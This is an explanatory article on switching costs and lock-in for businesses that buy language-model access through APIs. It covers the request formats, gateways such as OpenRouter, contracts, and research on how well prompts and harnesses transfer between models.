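# Switching costs and lock-in among language-model API providers

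## How software calls a language model, and what counts as lock-in

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most businesses that build software on one pay the company that made it for access. A shop's customer-service program, for example, sends each question over the internet to a model run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and receives an answer. The shop pays according to the amount of text sent and received. The program sends its requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A company that develops a model and sells access to it is a provider.

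Providers release new models every few months and often change their prices at the same time, so a business that chose well last year may find a better offer elsewhere today. Whether it can take that offer depends on the cost of switching. Economists have studied switching costs and lock-in since the 1980s, in markets such as bank accounts and printer ink. People who type questions into ChatGPT use the same kind of model but have no software to rewrite if they switch.

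### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer of the shop asks where an order is. To send the question to a language model, the shop's program needs an address, the place on the internet where the provider's servers accept requests, and a key, a long secret string that identifies the shop's account. Requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, also carry a date that identifies the version of the API, according to Anthropic's *API overview*. The provider's own code library adds most of this automatically.

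The request names a model, such as claude-opus-5-5, and limits the length of the reply. It also gives standing instructions, such as to answer on behalf of a shop, keep replies short and never promise a refund. Anthropic provides a separate field for these instructions. OpenAI also accepts them as messages labeled "developer" or "system", which take precedence over anything the user writes, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*.

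After the instructions, the request contains the whole conversation. *Using the Messages API* explains that by default Anthropic's servers keep nothing between requests, so the program sends every earlier message again each time. The earlier replies need not have come from Claude, so a program that keeps its own record can move an unfinished conversation from one provider's model to another's. OpenAI offers to store the conversation on its servers instead, in which case the program sends an identifier and the new message. Anthropic is testing a similar feature, but it deletes the stored messages within an hour of their last use.

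The model cannot look up an order by itself, so the program includes descriptions of tools, which are pieces of the shop's code that the model may request. Each description gives a name, a plain-language explanation and the format of the information the tool needs. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The program sends the question and the tool descriptions; the model replies with the name of a tool and an order number; the program runs the tool; the program sends a second request with the result; and the model writes the answer. Because the shop's code looks up the order, the order database stays where it is if the shop changes models.

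In Anthropic's sample exchange, the reply to "Hello, Claude" contains the text "Hello!", a code for why the model stopped, and a count of the text used. The program has to read that code because it must respond differently depending on whether the model completed its answer, reached the length limit, refused, or needs a tool.

Providers measure all this in tokens. A token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. For every million tokens, Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Input is everything in the request, including tool descriptions and any earlier conversation the program resends. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the twentieth request contains nearly 10,000, and the twenty requests together contain roughly 100,000, although the customer and the model wrote only 10,000.

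A prompt cache reduces that cost by storing text the servers have already processed so they can reuse it. On most of its models, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to read cached text. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.625 before a small charge for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the cost falls to $0.445. Large customers can also negotiate discounts case by case, so published prices may overstate what they pay.

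### Three different changes

A host is a company that runs a language model and answers requests to it, whether or not it developed the model. Anthropic sells Claude directly and also through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attract far more hosts. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by late that year. In some cases, more than 20 hosts offered the same model. Much of their data came from OpenRouter, the leading gateway. A gateway is a service between an application and several providers that translates requests and sends each to a chosen model.

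People say that a business has "switched" when it has done any of three quite different things. It may have moved to another host of the same model. A shop that calls Claude through Amazon and goes over to Google Cloud needs a new address and new credentials, and it has to check that the features it uses exist there, since these vary by host. It still depends on Anthropic. Open-weight models bring a small surprise here, because the same download can behave differently on another host. Kurup (2026), in *What Inference Provider Lock-In Actually Looks Like in Production*, gives the reason: hosts may compress the parameters or run them on different software, and either can alter the replies. (Kurup writes for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that itself sells hosting.)

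A business may also have moved to a newer model from the same provider. This can be as simple as changing the model name, but it sometimes takes more work. OpenAI accepts tool use with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol only through its Responses API, so a customer whose program uses tools through the older Chat Completions interface must change its code before upgrading to either model. Switching costs between one company's own products are not new. The economists Farrell and Klemperer (2006) note in *Coordination and Lock-In* that IBM's computers were incompatible with one another until the System/360 family. Customers cannot postpone the work indefinitely, because providers retire old models. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, according to Kurup.

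A customer stops depending on a provider only by moving to another provider's model. The visible part of that move is repointing, which means changing the address, key and model name in a program so that its requests go to another model. The customer also has to check or redo whatever they had fitted to the old model. Changing hosts in an afternoon therefore shows very little about how hard it is to leave a provider.

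A customer can also use two or more providers, or two or more models, at the same time, which is called multi-homing. Demirer and colleagues measure how many firms use several models in a month, so a firm that uses two Claude models could count as multi-homing even though it depends entirely on Anthropic. A firm that already sends some of its requests to a second provider has done part of the work of moving the rest, but it may have done much less if it uses that provider for an unrelated job.

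### Switching cost, lock-in and preference

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces switching costs to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer must duplicate for a new one. For a business that calls a model, the switching cost is the one-time cost it bears by moving to another provider and would avoid by staying. If a provider is about to retire the model a firm uses, the firm must test its software against a new model whether or not it changes providers, so only the extra testing caused by the move counts as a switching cost.

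Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. A customer who has learned a second supplier's product can return to the first without learning it again, but transactional costs recur with every switch. Switching language models involves both. A team that has written code for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's message formats can reuse it, but must check that its prompts produce good answers with each new model. A firm that changes provider every year should therefore expect some work each time.

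Some switching costs are purely contractual. Farrell and Klemperer's examples are frequent-flyer schemes and contracts that rebate past payments to buyers who stay. A prepaid balance that a firm would forfeit by leaving is also a contractual switching cost. Losing a negotiated discount is better treated as a reduction in the monthly gain from switching, because the loss recurs.

A customer is locked in when it would prefer a rival's offer but stays because the switching cost exceeds the gain. A firm with a very high switching cost but no better offer is not locked in, though it could become so if a better offer appears. A locked-in customer may still be able to leave; Farrell and Klemperer call lock-in "seldom absolute".

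A customer may renew because it is locked in or because it prefers the product. Klemperer's *Competition When Consumers Have Switching Costs* covers markets where switching is costly even between functionally identical products, so quality cannot explain why buyers stay. Language models do differ in quality, so a customer may stay for both reasons. A useful test is to imagine a new customer with the same needs and nothing yet built. It has to pay for setup with any provider, so it can choose on merit. If it would pick the existing customer's provider, the existing customer is probably staying by preference. If it would pick a rival, something other than merit is keeping the existing customer where it is.

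Shoppers tend to buy the brand they bought last time, which could reflect taste or a cost of switching, and data can sometimes separate the two. In *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia*, Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2010) found that this tendency remained for packaged consumer goods after they allowed flexibly for differences in taste. Their result suggests that repeat buying shouldn't all be attributed to preference, but it doesn't measure how much of the repeat buying of model access is inertia.

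### When a move pays for itself

A customer should move only if the monthly gain, multiplied by the number of months it lasts, exceeds the one-time cost:

monthly gain × months it lasts > switching cost

If a firm spends $50,000 a month on one provider's model and a rival of equal quality is 30% cheaper, switching saves $15,000 a month. If the change takes two engineers six weeks at $4,000 a week each, it costs 2 × 6 × $4,000 = $48,000 and pays back in 3.2 months.

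A firm that runs the same software for fewer users and spends $5,000 a month has the same $48,000 engineering bill, because the amount of code to change does not depend on the number of requests. It would save $1,500 a month by switching, so the payback takes 32 months. Scale can therefore determine whether a firm using the same software is locked in. If the price advantage lasts a year, switching pays for itself only if the firm spends more than about $13,300 a month. At $10,000 a month, it would pay $48,000 to save $36,000.

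How long a gain lasts is the hardest number to estimate. Demirer and colleagues found that the most-used model on OpenRouter typically kept its place for only a few months. Price gaps can close just as fast. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 for a million tokens of input and $50 for a million of output, and its successor costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* shows the same drop from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that switched from one provider to the other to save a fifth on its flagship model would have lost the advantage when the provider it left cut its own price. Savings also begin only after the six weeks of engineering, so the offer in the example has to last about 4.6 months from the day the engineers start.

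The gain is easy to overstate because models divide text into tokens differently. Kurup cites Anthropic's figure that its newer models produce about 30% more tokens from the same text than its earlier ones. If the cheaper rival's model produced 30% more tokens than the firm's present one, the firm would pay 0.7 times the price for 1.3 times the tokens, or 91% of its old bill. The saving would drop to $4,500 a month, and the payback period would lengthen from 3.2 months to 10.7. Some models also produce reasoning tokens, intermediate text that the customer pays for as output but may never see. The number of reasoning tokens is hard to predict before a trial.

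Other corrections lower the switching cost. If the provider is due to retire the firm's current model and the engineers would need two weeks to adapt to its successor anyway, the firm would spend $16,000 of the $48,000 even if it stayed. The switching cost is then $32,000, and the large firm recovers it in 2.1 months. New suppliers also sometimes cover part of the cost of moving, and they have more reason to do so for an account worth $35,000 a month than for one worth $3,500.

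People agree on how to calculate the cost of switching providers, but they disagree about which numbers to include and whether price and engineering time are the right things to count. Some think switching takes almost no work, because a few settings decide where a program's requests go. Others think lock-in comes from what customers build around the call, including the wording of instructions and the code that reads replies. Others think customers stay by preference, because one provider's models suit their work better than a rival's. Still others see the main risk in the provider's power to cut off a customer or change the terms of access, regardless of how much money or work a planned move would take.

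## The view that changing provider is nearly free

On one view, a business that calls a model through an API can change providers almost at will. Chua (2025) made this argument in *Switching cost for AI models is $0*, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that cost about $2 per million tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Chua put the cost of switching for API users at "practically close to $0" because every provider sells access through much the same kind of API. Chua contrasted this with email, arguing that a company that uses Google Workspace would not leave for a rival with identical features at half the price, because moving its data is too painful.

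Dhiren Navani, a software engineer at Zillow, made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Commoditization of LLMs*, published on BLOG@CACM, by comparing language models with databases. A firm that changes database has to move its data, shift live traffic and rewrite its queries in another dialect. Language models all take instructions in English, so Navani argued that prompts need no rewriting, and judged the differences between providers' APIs too small to matter much. Navani expected switching costs to rise if providers added long-term memory, since customers would leave that memory behind when they switched.

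If changing provider is nearly free, even small customers can recover the cost quickly. In the earlier example, a firm that spent $5,000 a month on a model needed 32 months to recover a $48,000 engineering bill. If the change instead takes one engineer one day, it costs $800 at the same wage. A rival that is 30% cheaper saves the firm $1,500 a month, so the firm recovers that cost in about 16 days.

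### Repointing a simple call

Here is a call to an OpenAI model, made with OpenAI's Python library. The capitalized words stand for values stored in the program's settings.

```
client = OpenAI(base_url=OPENAI_ADDRESS, api_key=OPENAI_KEY)
reply = client.chat.completions.create(
    model=OPENAI_MODEL, messages=conversation)
```

Google accepts requests in OpenAI's format for its Gemini models, so the same program can call Gemini:

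```
client = OpenAI(base_url=GEMINI_ADDRESS, api_key=GEMINI_KEY)
reply = client.chat.completions.create(
    model=GEMINI_MODEL, messages=conversation)
```

A program written for OpenAI's API can switch to Google's by changing only the address, the key and the model name. It still uses OpenAI's library and sends the conversation, including the standing instructions, exactly as before. The code that reads the reply also stays the same, because Google's server returns the text, the stop code and the token count in the same fields as OpenAI's.

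An engineer doing this would open an account with Google, create a key, change the three values and send a test question. If the reply looks right, the engineer might send a small share of real traffic to Gemini for a few days and then the rest. The engineer can reverse the move by restoring the old values.

Kurup, who argues against the view as a whole, agrees that this swap works. How long it takes depends partly on how the program's calls are organized. Vonk (2026), in *Dependency only becomes lock-in when you cannot switch*, points out that changing calls in forty places in a system is "a renovation", whereas a program that sends them all through one place needs only one new setting.

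### How OpenAI's format became the common one

OpenAI opened its Chat Completions API in March 2023, and many developers wrote their first model-calling code for it. Other companies had a reason to copy the format, because OpenAI's customers could then try their models by changing three values (the base URL, API key and model name) instead of rewriting code. Makers of free software for running open-weight models, such as vLLM, copied it for the same reason, and Google added support for it in late 2024. Anthropic kept its own format but later added a second endpoint that accepts OpenAI's, which it has recommended for testing and comparing models rather than for long-term use.

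Copying another company's interface raises a question of copyright. In Google v. Oracle (2021), the US Supreme Court considered about 11,500 lines of code that Google had copied from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned. The lines named and organized the tasks that Java programmers could call on. Google wrote its own code to carry out those tasks and put the result in Android, so that programmers could use what they already knew. The Court held by 6 votes to 2 that this was fair use, meaning copying that US law allows without permission. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covers such an interface, without deciding whether it does.

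A host that accepts OpenAI's format copies much less than Google did, mainly some field names and their arrangement, and it writes its own server software or uses someone else's. Its legal position therefore looks stronger than Google's, although fair use depends on the facts of each case. OpenAI has also published a formal description of its API under an open-source license, which would make it awkward for OpenAI to object later.

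No standards body maintains the format, and each host decides how much of it to support. Kurup cites a side-by-side test in which basic requests worked on every host, and the failures came from tool use and streaming (sending the reply piece by piece as the model writes it). Requests for structured data show how this happens. A program can attach a schema, a description of the fields it wants back, and OpenAI's strict setting guarantees a reply that fits. Together AI and Fireworks AI, two hosts of open-weight models, accept the schema in the same place, but they tell customers in their documentation to repeat it in the prompt because the model does not otherwise see it. A program written for OpenAI would run on either host without an error but might get back data in the wrong shape.

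OpenAI has moved on to its newer Responses API. To switch providers, a customer that uses this API and lets OpenAI store its conversations must first start storing them itself, in addition to changing three values.

### Translating between two formats

Anthropic's format differs from OpenAI's in more than field names. A gateway translates each request from one format to the other and translates the reply back. The table covers a program that keeps OpenAI's Chat Completions format while a gateway sends its requests to Claude.

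| Part of the exchange | OpenAI's format | Anthropic's format | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Messages in the conversation, labeled "developer" or "system" | A separate field outside the conversation | Moves the messages into the field |
| Length limit | Optional | Required | Adds a default if the program gave none |
| Tool description | Input format in a field named "parameters" | Input format in a field named "input_schema" | Renames and rearranges the fields |
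| Tool call | Arguments as a string of text, which the program must parse | Arguments as structured data | Turns the data into text |
| Tool result | A separate message labeled "tool" | A block in the next user message, before any text | Wraps the result and puts it first |
| Reason the reply ended | One code for a natural end and for a preset stopping phrase | A different code for each | Reports both with the single code |
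| Streaming | Fragments that all have the same shape | Named events that open, fill and close each block | Rewrites the events as fragments |
| Errors | Code 429 for too many requests and also for an exhausted budget | Code 429 for too many requests, usually 529 when the service is overloaded | Sorts them into one set of error types |

When a customer of the shop asks about an order, the program sends its usual request to the gateway. The gateway takes the shop's instructions out of the conversation, rearranges the tool description and forwards the request to Anthropic. Claude replies with a tool call that contains the order number as structured data, which the gateway converts to text because the program is written to parse text. The program looks up the order and returns the result as a "tool" message, which the gateway wraps inside a user message. Claude writes its answer, and the program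 reads it as if it came from OpenAI.

Most of these translations are mechanical, and an engineer could write them by hand instead of using a gateway, but a few lose information. Anthropic's two codes for a finished reply become one, so a program can no longer tell whether the model ended the reply on its own or produced a stopping phrase. A system message in the middle of a conversation may lose its position when the gateway moves it. Some settings have no counterpart at the other provider, so the gateway must either reject the request, which interrupts the service, or drop the setting, which leaves the program running without something its author asked for. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, has rejected such requests by default and offered an option to drop the setting silently.

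Error handling needs the most care. A program refused for sending too many requests should wait and try again, but waiting doesn't help if the customer has used up its budget. OpenAI returns the same error code, 429, in both cases, and only the accompanying text differs. Kurup adds that OpenAI and Anthropic use different names for their usage limits in the headers, the technical notes attached to each reply. A gateway or code library usually handles this, so it affects only teams that read the headers themselves.

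### What the Model Context Protocol adds

Moving tools to a new provider is a separate problem from moving requests. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way to connect tools and data to any application that uses a model. OpenAI and Google adopted it in 2025, and Anthropic transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation at the end of that year.

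With MCP, the shop would put its order lookup behind a small server. An application that connects to the server first requests a list of its tools, with each one's name, description and input format. When the model calls the lookup, the application sends the server the tool's name and the order number, and the server returns the result. An MCP server can also supply documents and ready-made prompts.

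A shared protocol saves work because a firm can reuse connectors. A firm with four applications and ten tools would need 40 connectors if every pair required its own, but only 14 if each application and each tool needed one. A firm that switches from one provider's coding assistant to another's can attach the same servers to the new one.

MCP doesn't cover the request to the model, so the application still has to put the tool descriptions into OpenAI's format or Anthropic's. A new model may also be worse at choosing tools from the same descriptions. For a program like the shop's, which already runs its own tools, MCP removes little of the work of changing provider. It matters more to firms that use a provider's finished products, where the connections to tools would otherwise be tied to the product.

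### Gateways and the sale of OpenRouter

A customer can run a gateway itself or buy one as a service. LiteLLM is mainly self-hosted, so a firm installs it on its own machines and gives it its keys for each provider. OpenRouter is a service. A customer opens one account, receives one key and pays one bill, and OpenRouter pays the companies that run the models.

A gateway can route requests, for example by sending simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. If Anthropic's servers return an overload error, it can also resend the request to a second model, so that the user notices only a delay. This works even in the middle of a conversation if the program keeps its own record of it. The second model needs testing in advance, since otherwise the user may get a bad answer instead of an error message.

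When OpenRouter (2026) announced its sale to the payments company Stripe, it said that it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. Stripe confirmed the purchase on August 19, 2026 but gave no price. The first reports put it above $7 billion, only months after investors had reportedly valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, cited estimates of $7.5 billion from the *New York Times* and more than $8 billion from Axios.

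Stripe completed its purchase of OpenRouter on November 10, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026). Stripe said it bought OpenRouter because businesses manage what they charge customers separately from what they spend on models, so they cannot easily see whether a given task makes money. It also said no single model is best for every task.

Vonk objects that a gateway moves the customer's dependence from the model's maker to whoever runs the gateway, which helps only as long as the gateway is easy to replace. All the customer's requests pass through one company, so an outage there cuts off every model at once. The gateway's owner also sets the fees and the routing rules. OpenRouter promised that routing would stay driven by "what's best for you, the user", and that no parent company would compromise its neutrality, but customers have to trust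 Stripe to keep that promise.

Leaving a gateway such as OpenRouter is easier than leaving a provider, because the customer can keep the same model. OpenRouter accepts OpenAI's format, so a customer can switch its program to another gateway, or to LiteLLM on its own machines, and keep using Claude with the prompts it has already tested. It may lose some prepaid credit and have to rebuild its routing rules. Albergotti (2026), in *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion*, suggests that gateways may become a commodity, with buyers seeing little difference between them.

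Kurup warns that a gateway also adds delay to every request, creates a new point of failure, and can misroute a request so that it returns a plausible but poor answer without any error. Kurup therefore advises a firm with only one provider to wait until it needs a second before adopting a gateway. Vonk, who uses only Claude for writing, decided against a gateway for that reason and keeps the instructions in plain text files that would work with any model.

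### What customers have promised to buy

Contracts seldom force customers to stay. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge by usage by default, according to Kurup, and a customer commits to a minimum only if it negotiates one. The best evidence on how many have done so is in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before going public.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the filing that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it has not yet earned. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion, so the contracted amount equals roughly four months of sales at that rate. Anthropic has also agreed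 to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and it owes much of that however little its customers use. To generate the cash for these commitments, the company wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

Some investors and analysts doubt that Anthropic's customers are locked in. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, quotes Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures, who argued against a very high valuation partly because customer loyalty isn't guaranteed. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said Anthropic still had to integrate so deeply with client companies that switching would be almost impossible, which suggests he thought customers could still leave.

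Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence that customers are allowed to leave than that their switching costs are low. Companies use these filings to warn investors of whatever might go wrong, and a customer who is free to leave tomorrow may still face months of work to switch. Anthropic also expects a small group of customers to keep supplying "a significant portion of our revenue" (filing quoted in McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*).

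Kahn reports that Anthropic has been steering large customers toward multi-year contracts that they cannot cancel, with a fixed minimum spend in return for cheaper tokens. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a month with Anthropic under a contract with a $30,000 monthly minimum. If it moved everything to a rival that is 30% cheaper, it would pay the rival $35,000 and still owe Anthropic $30,000, a total of $65,000. It would do best to move only the $20,000 above the minimum, which saves $6,000 a month instead of the $15,000 it would save without the contract. Such a firm may still be able to repoint its software in a day, but it cannot get most of the savings until the contract ends.

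### The same request, a different answer

The main objection is that a new model can accept the same requests without giving equivalent answers. A gateway can pass the shop's instructions to another model word for word, but the new model may read them more literally, refuse different requests or write longer replies. Vonk suspects that people who say they can switch in a day usually mean that the call works within a day. A firm may have put much of its effort into wording and surrounding code that suit one model.

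Defenders of the view reply that good models are now close substitutes for most tasks, so the differences between them seldom matter. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open models "are as good without the price tag" and called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Navani expected frequent releases to keep narrowing the gaps between providers.

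Models that are close substitutes can still make different mistakes. Suppose the shop's present model and a rival each answer 95% of 10,000 questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The rival then gets about 475 questions wrong that the present model gets right, and vice versa. Any rule or manual check that the shop wrote to catch the old mistakes will miss most of the new ones. The shop can find them with an evaluation set, a collection of test cases for checking whether a model does its job well enough. It needs one even if it stays with its provider, because the provider will eventually retire the present model.

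Models are also closer substitutes on short tasks than on long ones. Looking up an order takes one or two steps, so a model that gets each step right 98% of the time is nearly as useful as one that does so 99% of the time. If a coding agent has to get fifty steps in a row right, the same two models finish about 36% and 61% of their tasks. The reply is therefore most persuasive for short, routine jobs. Kurup, who generally favors open-weight models as insurance against lock-in, concedes that the strongest proprietary models still lead on many hard tasks.

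Even companies that sell easy switching describe models as different from one another. OpenRouter was founded on the belief that no single model would win every task, and in its announcement the company looked forward to a market where "no single model becomes the default by inertia". Routing is worth paying for only if models differ in price, speed or quality. A customer with many short tasks can easily take advantage of those differences, but one whose program depends on a single model's particular strengths has to check each task to find out what it would lose by switching.

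## The view that lock-in sits in what is built around the call

Others accept that a customer can repoint its program in a day, but argue that repointing is the smallest part of the work. The shop's engineers also wrote the instructions, the code that reads the replies, the tests that catch bad answers and the search through product documents, and fitted all of it to how one model behaves. Model swaps "behave more like product migrations" than configuration changes, according to Arize's *What we learned testing 7 models under the same agent harness*. Arize sells tools for testing AI software, so it gains if customers accept this view.

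The problem grows with agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many steps. *The Half-Life of Our Agent Infrastructure Is Now Months*, from the business document-management company Box, divides an agent into nine layers, including the model, the tests and the code that runs the tools. Box warns that a change in one layer "can invalidate assumptions in all the others".

### Prompts

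Engineers usually improve a prompt, the instructions and examples in a request, by adding lines to correct mistakes they have seen. Suppose the shop's model kept promising refunds, and an engineer added "NEVER discuss refunds". A different model that follows instructions more literally might refuse to explain how to return a faulty kettle. The program would report no error, so the shop would learn of the problem from its tests or from annoyed customers. An engineer would then reword the line and run the tests again.

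*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance drops when a prompt optimized for one model is used on another. The researchers' software rewrote a prompt many times for each model, kept the version that scored best, and ran it on other models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, OpenAI's o3 solved 92.27% with GPT-4o's prompt and 98.37% with its own, a difference of ten problems. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, solved 68.70% with GPT-5's prompt and 79.47% with its own. GPT-5 lost only 2.4 percentage points with Llama's prompt. The gaps were larger on agent work. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, o3 resolved 27% more tasks with an adapted version of o4-mini's prompt than with the original.

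A new model given the old prompt may or may not beat the old model, depending on the task. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o solved 5.45%, while o3 solved 48.61% with GPT-4o's prompt and 58.79% with its own, so reusing the prompt gave about four fifths of the possible gain. On the easier MBPP problems, GPT-4o solved 79.80%, and o3 solved 77.92% with GPT-4o's prompt and 80.86% with its own. Moving to the stronger model without changing the prompt would therefore have given slightly worse results on MBPP.

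Other researchers compared a borrowed prompt with a plain one, and their results are mixed:

- In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for chess puzzles and tried them on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairs of models, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.
- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), another model's prompt raised scores by 1.3 points on average, against 3.5 for a model's own.
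- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers swapped prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy fell by 1.4% on average, though about 90% of the individual answers stayed the same.
- In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked. These usually worked on other models too, but the one for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five of the others.

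A likely explanation is that a tuned prompt mixes general advice about the task, which helps most models, with corrections for one model's mistakes, which can hinder another.

Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction at Amazon in *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*. They found that task descriptions transfer reliably between models, but that output-format rules and provider-specific conventions need adapting. Their task was to extract attributes such as color and screen size from 128,000 product records. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds. Across five models working from text alone, F1 was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower with the unchanged prompt than with an adapted one.

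Doing that adaptation by hand took about 60 person-days per model, or six weeks for two engineers, which would cost $48,000 at the wages in the earlier example. The adapted prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also raised the cost of each request from 5.1 cents to 16.2 cents. Many firms would sensibly keep the old prompt and accept the lost point.

### Output format and refusals

Programs that read a model's replies depend on their format. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a change of model at Verint, which sells customer-service software. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was near retirement. Each reply had to be in XML, a format that labels every part of a text, and include a flag if the model could not answer. The team tried eleven replacements and dropped two open-weight models from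 OpenAI because they could not produce the XML consistently. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which the team quickly fixed by adding examples of correct output to the prompt.

A change in how often a model declines to answer is harder to notice than a format failure, which leaves the program unable to read the reply. On Verint's test questions, Claude 3 Haiku replied "I don't know" 11.7% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. If those rates held in use, Nova would answer about 500,000 more chats a month than Haiku. That helps only if the extra answers are right, since Verint prefers an "I don't know" to a confident mistake.

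Fixing one behavior can disrupt another. When Casey and colleagues used software to tune the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, the model made fewer errors on Verint's questions, but the share it answered with "I don't know" rose from 2.1% to as much as 7.5%. The tuned prompts did not improve accuracy on a public test set.

Models also differ in how reliably they follow a firm's rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) changed the model under an agent and measured how often the agent still complied after being put under pressure. The rates were 97.1% for Gemma, 94.5% for DeepSeek and 93.8% for GLM. A move from Gemma to GLM would therefore more than double the failures, from 290 to 620 in every 10,000 such tests. A team would need a large set of deliberately difficult test cases to detect the difference before its customers did.

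### Tools and the harness

A harness is the code around a model that gives it instructions, tools and context and acts on its replies. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, Box's chief technology officer, expects companies to see "the most severely different results based on the harness" and less difference between the leading models. Kus said that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and that a new model may act differently. Box now tests harnesses and models together to find which pairs work.

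Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Finding the Right Fit*. They paired five models with four harnesses that accept models from several providers, and added the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI make for their own models. The table gives the number of tasks solved, out of 63, on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
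|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| The provider's own (Claude Code or Codex) | 31 | 35 |

A firm that runs GPT-6 Astra in the PI harness and switches only the model to Claude would see its solved tasks fall from 38 to 19. If it also moved to the OpenHands harness, Claude would solve 36. The 19-task drop is too large to be chance, though a gap of two or three tasks could be. A firm that tested Claude only in its existing harness would conclude that Claude was far worse, and might stay with OpenAI as a result.

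Some of these differences can be explained from the run logs. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs on two of the benchmarks froze on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limits on most commands and did well in PI. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, which ended 55 runs. In 48 of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3 kept trying to edit a file without supplying the new text. Kimi scored highest on all three of the study's benchmarks in openJiuwen, which catches more of these errors.

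A team can find such problems by checking the logs for runs that stop early or hang, or by checking the bill. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it also solved fewer tasks. The fix may be as simple as adding a time limit, or the team may have to choose or build another harness.

A harness tuned for one model can help or hurt another, depending on what it contains. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) used software to build a harness for each of several open-weight models, then tested the models with each other's harnesses. On a set of software-security tasks, the harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. The same harness raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, because it included general repair procedures that the weaker model lacked. Gemma's own harness raised its success rate by 32.2 points.

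*MemoHarness* (2026) tested a harness tuned with GPT-5.3-Codex, unchanged, on six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, by an average of 9.8 points. The baseline was each model's ordinary harness, so one tuned for that model might have done better still. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models on a single benchmark, but that one shared harness was a reasonable choice across all of them.

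Some harnesses tie a customer to a provider more directly. Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness* notes that many ready-made harnesses work with particular models, such as Claude Code with Anthropic's and Codex with OpenAI's. A firm that builds on one of these has to replace it when switching providers. The firm may be able to get good results without that tie. Li and colleagues found that Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score, though Claude Code gave Claude its highest on two of three benchmarks.

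### Tests that depend on a model

A firm needs an evaluation set to find most of these problems, but the set may depend on the old model. Engineers may have copied the expected answers from that model or collected only the questions it got wrong. Many teams also use a language model to grade replies, and the grader makes mistakes too.

Casey and colleagues measured automatic grading mistakes at Verint. Three people marked 146 answers by hand, and the team compared their marks with those of its best automatic grader, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet. On Verint's own questions, the grader passed 90.5% of the correct answers but also 37.5% of the wrong ones. If a new model answered ten more questions in every hundred correctly, the grader's pass rate would rise by only 10 × (0.905 − 0.375) = 5.3 points. A team that trusted the raw score would therefore see only about half of any real improvement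 or decline.

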